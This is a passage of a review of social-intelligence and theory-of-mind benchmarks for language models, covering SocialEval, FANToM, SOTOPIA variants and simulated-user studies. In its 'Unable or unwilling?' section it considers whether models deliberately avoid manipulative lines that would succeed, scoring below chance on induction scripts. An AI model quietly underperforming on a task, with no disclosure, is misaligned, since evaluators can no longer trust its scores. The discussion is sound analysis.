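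| Situation | Own interests | Others' interests | Scripts | Share of endings that are successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial** | | | | |
| Cooperation | Pursue | Pursue | 25 | 13% |
| Negotiation | Pursue | Balance | 29 | 15% |
| Assistance | Balance | Pursue | 26 | 16% |
| Altruism | Sacrifice | Pursue | 26 | 8% |
| **Proself** | | | | |
| Competition | Pursue | Neglect | 27 | 17% |
| **Antisocial** | | | | |
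| Induction | Balance | Neglect | 10 | 14% |
| Conflict | Sacrifice | Neglect | 10 | 16% |

Induction means getting other people to act against their own interests. The last column is the average number of successful endings divided by the average number of plot lines.

### What random choices would score

Chen and colleagues report that scripts have an average of 9.46 plot lines, of which 1.41 end in success, so picking an ending at random would succeed about 15% of the time. But their figures for the seven situations imply an average of 10.5 plot lines, which would lower the estimate to 13%.

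A model picks lines, however, not endings. Suppose a script has four endings, and the only successful one comes after three two-way choices, with any wrong choice ending the story. A player who chose lines at random would succeed one time in eight, even though one ending in four is successful. Without the layout of every script, 13% to 15% is only a rough guide.

### Scores in Chinese and English

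Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could pick lines that show a particular ability, such as persuasion. These are the results for both tasks:

| | Goals, Chinese | Goals, English | Abilities, Chinese | Abilities, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 61.8% | 55.2% | 80.2% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.1% | 45.7% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| o1 | 47.0% | 45.4% | 77.3% | 75.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47.0% | 45.2% | 77.6% | 75.3% |
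| GPT-4o | 44.6% | 42.7% | 74.8% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 36.9% | 34.2% | 71.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8% | 28.2% | 60.8% | 56.8% |

Chen and colleagues report that the best model on goals in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1, scores 23.8% lower than people in relative terms. The absolute difference is 14.7 percentage points. In English, the best model is 9.5 points behind people on goals. On abilities, the best models are less than 4 points behind people in either language.

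The gap may be larger for goals because errors accumulate. Three choices with about two options each lead to about ten endings, so a typical run probably involves about three choices. If success required three right choices in a row, people's 61.8% would mean they got each choice right about 85% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 47.1% would mean about 78%. The difference of 7 points per choice would then grow to about 15 points by the end.

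All the models did worse in English than in Chinese. Some of the drop could come from translation, because the screenwriters wrote in Chinese and GPT-4o translated the scripts, which professionals then checked. Unfamiliar settings could also contribute, since one script takes place among the concubines of a Chinese emperor and another is based on the classic novel *Journey to the West*.

The newest model in these results, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. There don't seem to be any published SocialEval scores for 2026 models. *SAVOIR* (2026) cites the benchmark only as related work. *ZenGen* (2026) tests newer models on ToMBench, Hi-ToM and other question sets instead, and the *SocialRL* study by Wang and colleagues uses SOTOPIA and AgentSense. Models have improved a lot on most of the other benchmarks since early 2025, so the 14.7-point gap is probably out of date.

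### How much the human baseline can bear

The human scores come from 20 graduate students, who each played 14 scripts and answered 160 ability questions. Fourteen scripts would be two for each kind of situation, or at most 40 attempts per kind. A success rate of 65% over 40 attempts has a margin of error of about 15 points. For conflict, people scored 37.5% in Chinese and DeepSeek-R1 scored 30.5%, a gap too small to show which did better.

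The overall average is more reliable, with a margin of about 6 points if all 20 students played in each language. The gap in Chinese is much larger than that margin, but the gap in English is less certain. Chen and colleagues also conclude that people do significantly worse in English, but they report statistical tests only for the models' scores.

The 100% listed as the "best" human result is not very informative, because it seems to combine the best result for each kind of situation, and someone could score 100% on a given kind by succeeding in two scripts.

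With ten scripts, a success rate should be a multiple of 10%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.85% on induction. Chen and colleagues don't explain the figure. They may have averaged many runs or started the model at several points in each script.

### Matching lines to 32 abilities

The second task turns every line in the scripts into a multiple-choice question, for a total of 2,493. The right answer is the original line, and the wrong ones are plausible lines that don't show the ability being tested. For instance, Ming Qin's plea to the bullies becomes a persuasion question about what he should say to get away safely, at least for now. In the wrong answers, he hands over the money but threatens to tell the teacher, warns the bullies that they will regret this, or advises them to earn money honestly.

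The list of 32 abilities comes from a psychological inventory called the BESSI. It includes trust, leadership and anger management, but also time management, organisational skill and artistic skill. In one question, Cinderella's stepsister shows how well she can organise her belongings by planning an outfit around a pair of ugly earrings. Self-management, the group that contains most such skills, accounts for 38% of the ability labels, so the total score partly measures skills that most people wouldn't call social intelligence.

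Choosing a line that shows an ability also differs from choosing one that achieves the character's goal. In one script, Li Xiang can control zombies and wants to survive and grow stronger, whatever happens to others. The question asks what an "ethically responsible" Li Xiang would do, and the most fitting answer is to order all the zombies to jump off tall buildings, which works against his goal of using them to gain power. Many questions describe the ability, so a model can often find the answer by matching a line to the description, without predicting how anyone will react. This is another reason models come closer to human performance on these questions than on reaching goals.

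Chen and colleagues also fed questions with their right answers into two Llama models and found that the models' internal representations of the five groups of abilities formed separate clusters, more clearly in the larger model. They compare these clusters to functional regions of the human brain. But the clusters could also reflect the wording of the questions. A model could represent a question about optimism that contains the word "optimistic" differently from one about teamwork just because the words differ. Running the same analysis on the lines without the questions would be a better test.

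### Pleasant lines that lead to failure

Chen and colleagues found that models tend to choose pleasant lines even when these lead to failure. They first labelled every line as positive, neutral or negative, according to the feelings, thoughts and actions it expresses. They then kept only the choices that met these conditions:

- People succeeded in the script and the model failed.
- The script has only one successful ending.
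- At the same turning point, people and the model picked lines with different labels that led to different endings.

The second condition rules out cases in which a pleasant line and a harsh one would both have worked. These are the labels of the lines that people and some of the models chose:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Goals reached overall, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 32% | 30% | 61.8% |
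| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 34% | 27% | 47.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41% | 33% | 26% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 25% | 20% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 24% | 17% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65% | 20% | 15% | 36.9% |

In 29% of these disagreements, GPT-4o picked a positive line where people picked a negative one. The reverse happened in 14%.

The selection leaves out scripts in which a pleasant line helped a model succeed where people failed, so it can't show how much the preference hurts models' performance overall. But the researchers found a similar preference across all the scripts, so the preference isn't limited to failures.

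Chen and colleagues point out that models whose choices look more like people's also reach more goals. But those models are also stronger in general, which could explain both results. DeepSeek-R1 chose positive lines about as often as people did and still scored 14.7 points below them, so choosing positive lines too often can't be its main problem. It may choose harsh and positive lines at the wrong moments.

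### Unable or unwilling?

A model might choose a pleasant line because it wrongly predicts that the line will work. Or it might correctly predict that a harsher line would work better but avoid it because its developer trained it not to manipulate or threaten people. In one script, the protagonist is a spy who must extract information from another spy and finally "eliminate" him. A model that avoids these actions may still understand the situation.

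Scores for the different situations offer some support for unwillingness. These are the results in Chinese:

| | People | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 64.9% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| Competition | 55.0% | 32.2% | 27.6% |
| Induction | 65.0% | 26.9% | 21.4% |
| Conflict | 37.5% | 30.5% | 25.2% |

The gap is by far the largest on induction, where the protagonist has to get people to act against their own interests. In English, three small models scored only 9% on it, which is lower than the share of endings that are successful (14%). Unless this is an accident of having just ten scripts, those models were avoiding the lines that lead to success.

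However, antisocial scripts make up only 13% of the benchmark. When each situation is weighted by its number of scripts, the antisocial scripts account for about 3 points of DeepSeek-R1's gap in Chinese, competition for about 4, and the prosocial scripts, where safety training should interfere least, for about 7. Claude 3 Opus also had the highest score of any model on the antisocial scripts, 29.7%, although we might expect a low score given how much work its developer puts into safety training.

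People's opinions of newer models also point to a lack of skill. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, wrote a character's thoughts and next reply in a given scene. Trained annotators compared the results in pairs and explained their preferences. Six of the ten most common themes in their comments concerned the character's behavior, and the comments were especially negative about calming conflicts and seeing things through to the end. Being too nice to threaten anyone would not explain a model's failure to calm a conflict.

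Wang and colleagues conclude that models are worse at acting than at understanding. The comments are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because annotators may care more about what a character says than about the reasoning behind it. *Social Arena* also has no human-written replies for comparison. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) makes that comparison using 312 real conversations from a social networking app. The best models analysed the situations better than a human expert but wrote worse replies than people.

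Both explanations are probably partly right. Unwillingness is the more natural explanation for induction, and a lack of skill is the more natural one for the prosocial scripts. Researchers could separate the two by asking a model to predict, as an outsider, which line in the script will succeed. If it predicted that the harsh line would work but didn't choose it as the protagonist, it would be unwilling rather than unable. They could also compare models before and after safety training. Chen and colleagues did neither, but their prompt made the models give reasons for every choice, and those reasons might already provide some evidence.

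The distinction matters to anyone choosing an assistant. A model may give bad advice to someone like Ming Qin if it can't tell when politeness will fail, while one that refuses to trick people will lose points on SocialEval for behaviour most users would want.

### Choosing a line or writing one

In a real conversation, Ming Qin would not have to choose between two set lines. The options may help a model by including a good reply it would never have thought of. They can also limit it, since neither option lets Ming Qin shout for help or pretend that his father is waiting outside.

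To check whether this matters, Chen and colleagues had five models write the protagonist's next line themselves, 100 times in each language. Annotators judged that the written line resembled one of the options 67% of the time in Chinese and 60% in English. The rates were 75% and 64% for GPT-4o, and 57% and 43% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. When a line resembled an option, the models chose that option about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that multiple choice effectively reflects what models would say.

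The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Multiplying the two rates, a model's own reply matched the line it chose only 54% of the time in Chinese and 48% in English. Over three choices, if the matches are independent, its own replies would follow the same path through the script about 16% of the time in Chinese and 11% in English. A different path could still end in success, but the score doesn't measure whether it would.

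The prompt also limited the replies by listing the 32 abilities, requiring the models to use one, and setting an approximate length. The screenwriters had written their lines to show the same abilities, so these instructions probably made the replies more similar to the options.

In *Social Arena*, by contrast, models write their own replies, and people decide which is better. In one scene, Alex's start-up has just raised money, while Jamie, a former colleague, has been working weekends and answering emails at 2 a.m. Alex speaks next and has to respond without sounding smug or pitying. Providing two replies to choose from would remove much of the difficulty.

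SocialEval's scripts cost about $6,000 to write and can be used to score any number of new models without further ratings, whereas the human judgments cost $132,400. The annotators also have to guess how Jamie would take each reply, because each model writes only one.

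## Simulated partners compared with real people

A role-play between two models leaves out much of what makes ordinary conversation difficult. Researchers have added some of the missing features and measured the effect:

- Vagueness: Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Veil*, made one of two speakers talk vaguely, which cut mutual understanding by more than half.
- Unstated goals: Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, hid each speaker's private information from the other, and pairs of models became significantly worse at finding a mutual friend.
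- Shared history: in LIFELONG-SOTOPIA, a memory of earlier meetings helped GPT-4o a little in the scenes that needed it.
- Tone and gesture: pictures are the closest substitute so far, and GPT-5.4 did far worse on CoMMET's perception stories when it needed the illustrations.

None of these studies measures the effect of interruptions, goals that change during a conversation, or real consequences. In SOTOPIA, the players take strict turns, each keeps one goal throughout, and a buyer who overpays for a chair loses no real money.

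### Who was in the room: FANToM

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual false-belief stories with group conversations that people join and leave. In one, Kailey leaves to get coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her new golden retriever. The text doesn't state that Kailey missed this, so the model has to work it out from when she left and came back.

A GPT-3.5 model wrote the 256 conversations, and crowd workers checked them. For each fact that somebody missed, there are six types of question:

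| Type | Example | Answer format |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, open | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | Own words |
| Belief, choice | The same question | One of two options |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to "What breed is Linda's dog?" | Names |
| Answerability, yes or no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes or no |
| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Names |
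| Information access, yes or no | Does Sally know this? | Yes or no |

Kailey doesn't know the breed. The wrong option, that she believes it is a golden retriever, shares more words with the conversation, so a model that only matches words will tend to pick it.

FANToM's consistency score is the share of facts for which a model or person answers every question correctly. People scored 87.5% on a version of the score that leaves out the open-ended question. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% in October, although OpenAI labelled it as the same model version both times. Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, scored 53.7% after training on other FANToM conversations.

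This score is very strict. The benchmark's totals imply about a dozen questions per fact, so a model that got 90% of them right, with errors falling at random, would score only 28%. People had an easier test, with about four questions per fact, because Kim and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions, which they considered redundant for people. If people had made mistakes at the same rate on all twelve, they would have scored about 67%, still far above GPT-4.

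Small models still did badly, and training on ExploreToM's stories didn't help the one Sclar and colleagues tested. The strongest models have improved greatly on Hi-ToM since 2023, so they would probably also do much better on FANToM.

FANToM's model still only reads a conversation. It never has to decide whether to tell Kailey about the dog.

### One writer or two speakers

Researchers can simulate a conversation in two ways. One model can write the whole dialogue, or two models can each play a character without seeing the other's goal, as in SOTOPIA. Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on SOTOPIA's tasks, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, and added a third condition in which the two players could see each other's goals and secrets. GPT-4 judged how well the characters reached their goals.

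The single writer did significantly better than two players with hidden goals. In the mutual-friend task, this was because it could see both characters' lists of friends. On average, it named the mutual friend 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% for separate players. Players who could see each other's lists did about as well as the single writer.

In bargaining, players who could see each other's goals still did significantly worse than a single writer controlling both characters, so knowing the goals doesn't explain the writer's advantage. The writer ended 94% of these conversations with a sale, compared with 30% for separate players with hidden goals, who often failed because one of them walked away. The writer can simply make both characters agree. More sales don't necessarily mean better bargaining, since a sensible seller turns down some offers.

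Human raters also found the single writer's dialogues more natural. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of these dialogues to see whether it would become a better player. The trained model's conversations sounded as natural as the writer's, and its sales rate rose to 93%, but it hardly improved at finding mutual friends. It had learned to name a friend early, but it lacked the information that made this work for the writer.

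So a smooth simulated conversation is poor evidence of social skill if one model wrote both sides. Readers can't always tell whether one did. Zhou and colleagues had to look through the code of one earlier simulation to find out that it had used a single writer.

### Vague, indirect and upset partners

Xuan and colleagues adapted SOTOPIA scenarios and gave one speaker a communication barrier:

- Semantic vagueness: the speaker uses words like "it" without making clear what they refer to.
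- Sociocultural mismatch: the speaker is indirect, for instance saying "We'll think about it" to mean no.
- Emotional interference: the speaker is too upset to explain the problem properly.

The other speaker was the model under test, which received no special instructions. Each barrier had 180 conversations, and another 180 had no barrier. GPT-4o scored them on several of SOTOPIA's scales and on two new ones, where 5 is best. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

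| | No barrier | Vague | Indirect | Upset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion (0 to 10) | 7.60 | 5.61 | 5.35 | 5.25 |
| Relationship (−5 to 5) | 3.41 | 1.91 | 1.95 | 1.61 |
| Mutual understanding (1 to 5) | 4.56 | 1.76 | 2.41 | 2.03 |
| Confusion resolved (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 1.48 | 1.78 | 1.51 |

The three other models, all small, also did worse with every barrier. Across the four models, relationship scores fell by an average of 45% and goal scores by 20% to 30%. Xuan and colleagues conclude that social reasoning is more fragile than the pursuit of goals. But the percentages are misleading because the relationship scale has its zero in the middle. In points, GPT-4o-mini lost an average of 2.2 on goals and only 1.6 on relationships.

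Mutual understanding fell sharply by any measure, but the tested model isn't the only cause. The difficult speaker had instructions to do things like withhold confirmation, so a patient person might also have failed to reach an understanding. No people played the tested role, so the study can't show how much better a person would do. Telling the models to ask clarifying questions and paraphrase what they had heard made almost no difference, and training them on successful conversations helped only a little.

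Three human annotators rated each of 120 conversations and identified the barrier, or its absence, 68% of the time. Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.8 on both new scales. This correlation is high partly because the sample mixed normal conversations with badly disrupted ones. Vagueness lowered mutual understanding by 2.1 points in the annotators' ratings, compared with 2.7 in GPT-4o's. These checks show that readers could recognise the barriers, but they don't show that people who are vague or upset talk like this.

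### Film and games

*MovieGraph-ToM*, by Wei, Ni and colleagues, contains about 65,600 questions based on 30 feature films. The model receives part of the script and up to five still frames, then answers a series of linked questions about what the characters believe and why they act as they do. Models often chose the right answer but couldn't explain it coherently, and their accuracy fell sharply when the wrong options were plausible.

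Films add facial expressions, gestures and motives that develop over a long plot. However, the model sees only selected excerpts without sound, so it doesn't have to remember the whole film and can't hear tone of voice. SoMi-ToM, which Fan and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses embodied gameplay, in which characters act in a virtual world. According to Wei and colleagues, it tests whether models can infer goals and beliefs from video and the state of the game.

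### Replacing simulated users with people

The most direct way to check a simulated partner is to replace it with a person while keeping the task and the tested model the same. SOTOPIA's human comparison did this on only 20 tasks. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons of simulated and human users as scarce.

Two larger studies followed in 2026, both using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests and another model plays the customer. These conversations are narrower than SOTOPIA's, but a program can check the outcome, such as whether the agent changed the right order.

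Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most general-purpose simulators it did better, reaching 77.8% at best. The simulated customers behaved differently from people, as these figures for GPT-4o show:

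| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, whereas a person might just say that they need help with a return. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. They combined the measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. A prompt based on the findings and meant to make GPT-5-mini more humanlike made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

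Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed 1.11 points higher than people did, a difference of more than half the width of the scale. The automatic check of the outcome was also a poor substitute for people's opinions. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it had marked as failures. In some of these, the agent had correctly refused a request.

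In the second study, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent. First, they changed only the simulated customer, which moved the agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then had people do 18 of the tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty, and measured how far the simulated results were from the human ones:

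$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\,\left|h_i-s_i\right|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error. Here h<sub>i</sub> is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, s<sub>i</sub> is its success rate with simulated users, and w<sub>i</sub> is the share of human attempts at that level.

Similar average success rates can hide large calibration errors. The researchers chose the tasks so that the agent would succeed with simulated customers 50% of the time on average. With speakers of Standard American English, it succeeded 50.6% of the time, but the calibration error was still 11.7 points. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the error was 20.3 points. The error was also high for young Indian participants, at 18.9 points. A test that uses only simulated customers would not show the difference between the two American groups.

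On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants but never with simulators. Part of that gap is probably due to how Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks. They counted a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, which would happen about a third of the time even if the agent's true success rate on the task were 20%. This selection method doesn't explain why tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation had a 39.0% success rate with people.

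Participants in both studies played customers and had no money or parcel at stake, so real customers could differ from simulated ones even more than these participants did.

### Does a simulated ranking predict people's ratings?

A simulation that overrates every model may still help someone choose between them if it ranks them correctly. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SimulatorArena* with 909 conversations in which people used one of nine AI assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document. They then had GPT-4o play the users and a model rate the assistants.

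With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o also received a profile of each user, with details such as their knowledge, message length and how they give feedback.

These results are encouraging, but Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the real conversations, so simulating a new kind of task would first require some conversations with people. The assistants also ranged from GPT-4o to much weaker models. In the writing task, people rated all of them similarly except Microsoft's small Phi-3 models, so the correlation there may mostly show that the simulation could identify the weakest assistants.

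*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, found much less agreement between simulated and real users. Members of the public used language models for help with medical scenarios, and the researchers repeated the experiment with simulated users. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated. The researchers also gave the models exam questions on the same topics. The models did better on these questions than with real users in 26 of 30 comparisons, and the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated.

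The two studies measured different things. People's ratings of a tutor depend partly on how clearly it writes, which a simulation can reproduce fairly well. Getting useful medical help also depends on what the person thinks to mention and how they understand the reply. None of this work tested whether a high rank on ToMBench or SOTOPIA predicts how people would rate a model.

### What simulation is good for

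Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on their human conversations. Simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation, so they could test nine more assistants, including GPT-5, which came first in both tasks.

Simulation also gives researchers more control. Xuan and colleagues could make one speaker vague and leave everything else unchanged, which would be hard with human volunteers. Researchers can also test how a model responds to someone with depression without anyone having to reveal anything private.

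Researchers can rerun a simulation with the same simulated users, whereas two groups of people may give quite different results. In Dou and colleagues' writing task, two people who used the same assistant for the same topic rated it differently 78.5% of the time. But a simulation is repeatable only while the model playing the user stays available and unchanged. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't use Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench study, because Anthropic had retired it.

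Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. This seems sensible, especially for models with similar scores.

### Do higher theory-of-mind scores help people?

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took methods designed to raise theory-of-mind scores and tested whether they make a model more useful in conversation. They applied these four to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B:

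- Foresee and reflect: a prompt tells the model to anticipate the user's needs and likely follow-up questions before it answers.
- Perspective-taking: a prompt tells it to consider what the user already knows and wants.
- Fine-tuning: the model trains on ExploreToM's stories, with one character's name changed to "I".
- Reinforcement learning: the model earns rewards for correct answers to similar stories (Llama only).

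Seven of the nine tasks have a measurable result: questions in five subjects, such as physics and moral reasoning, plus coding and document editing. Simulated users took part in these seven, and no method produced a statistically significant improvement. On the subject questions, overall accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 percentage points. The largest change had an effect size of only 0.05, where 0 means no difference.

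Gong and colleagues scored the other two tasks, mental health counselling and emotional support, on seven qualities, including empathy and safety. Both prompts raised GPT-4o's average on counselling by a statistically significant 0.21 points. The effect was clearest for listening, with effect sizes of 0.38 and 0.51. Training lowered some of Llama's scores. For example, reinforcement learning reduced its ethics score by 0.35 points on counselling and 0.40 on emotional support.

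The researchers then recruited 100 people, 50 for each model. Each person chose one of six problems that meant something to them, such as a breakup, a job crisis or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation about it. In every round they ranked anonymous replies from all the versions of the model, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. The table shows these rankings next to the versions' scores on a first-person version of Hi-ToM and on the counselling task:

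| Version | Hi-ToM | Counselling | Average rank (lower is better) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | | | | |
| Unchanged | 49.0% | 7.37 | 2.53 | 21.9% |
| Foresee and reflect | 50.7% | 7.58 | 2.48 | 29.1% |
| Perspective-taking | 51.3% | 7.58 | 2.43 | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.0% | 7.40 | 2.56 | 22.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| Unchanged | 33.5% | 7.37 | 3.09 | 19.2% |
| Foresee and reflect | 38.8% | 7.39 | 2.97 | 23.8% |
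| Perspective-taking | 37.5% | 7.49 | 2.88 | 23.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.1% | 7.36 | 2.98 | 22.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | – | 7.38 | 3.08 | 11.3% |

The average ranks were very close to what random ranking would produce, which is about 2.5 for every GPT-4o version and about 3 for every Llama version. The researchers measured agreement between participants with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama, and neither result was statistically significant. The study had enough participants to detect a W of about 0.1, so it could have missed a smaller shared preference.

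Gong and colleagues conclude that better results on static benchmarks don't always carry over to conversation. But most of the methods produced little improvement on the static benchmarks. GPT-4o gained at most three points on Hi-ToM, and the perspective-taking prompt slightly lowered both models' scores on a first-person version of ToMi.

Reinforcement learning is a better test because it raised Llama's ToMi score from 60.5% to 80.6%. People gave that version almost exactly the same average rank as the unchanged model and put it first less often. This is good evidence that a small model trained on stories similar to ToMi's can get much better at ToMi without getting any better at supporting someone. It doesn't show whether a more general improvement in theory of mind would make a model more helpful to people.

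The study's design may also have hidden some benefits. All the versions replied to the same conversation, so a version that asked a useful question could build on the answer only if the participant had ranked its reply first. Participants also judged only emotional support, so the study did not test whether they would notice a difference when coding or editing a document.

The participants did have preferences, despite the low agreement. Some wanted empathy before any advice, while others found this too long and preferred a short list of things to do. Several complained that the models repeated advice they had already tried, or suggested a crisis line just because they had mentioned feeling down. One reply can't suit all of them, so a model would have to find out what each person wanted.
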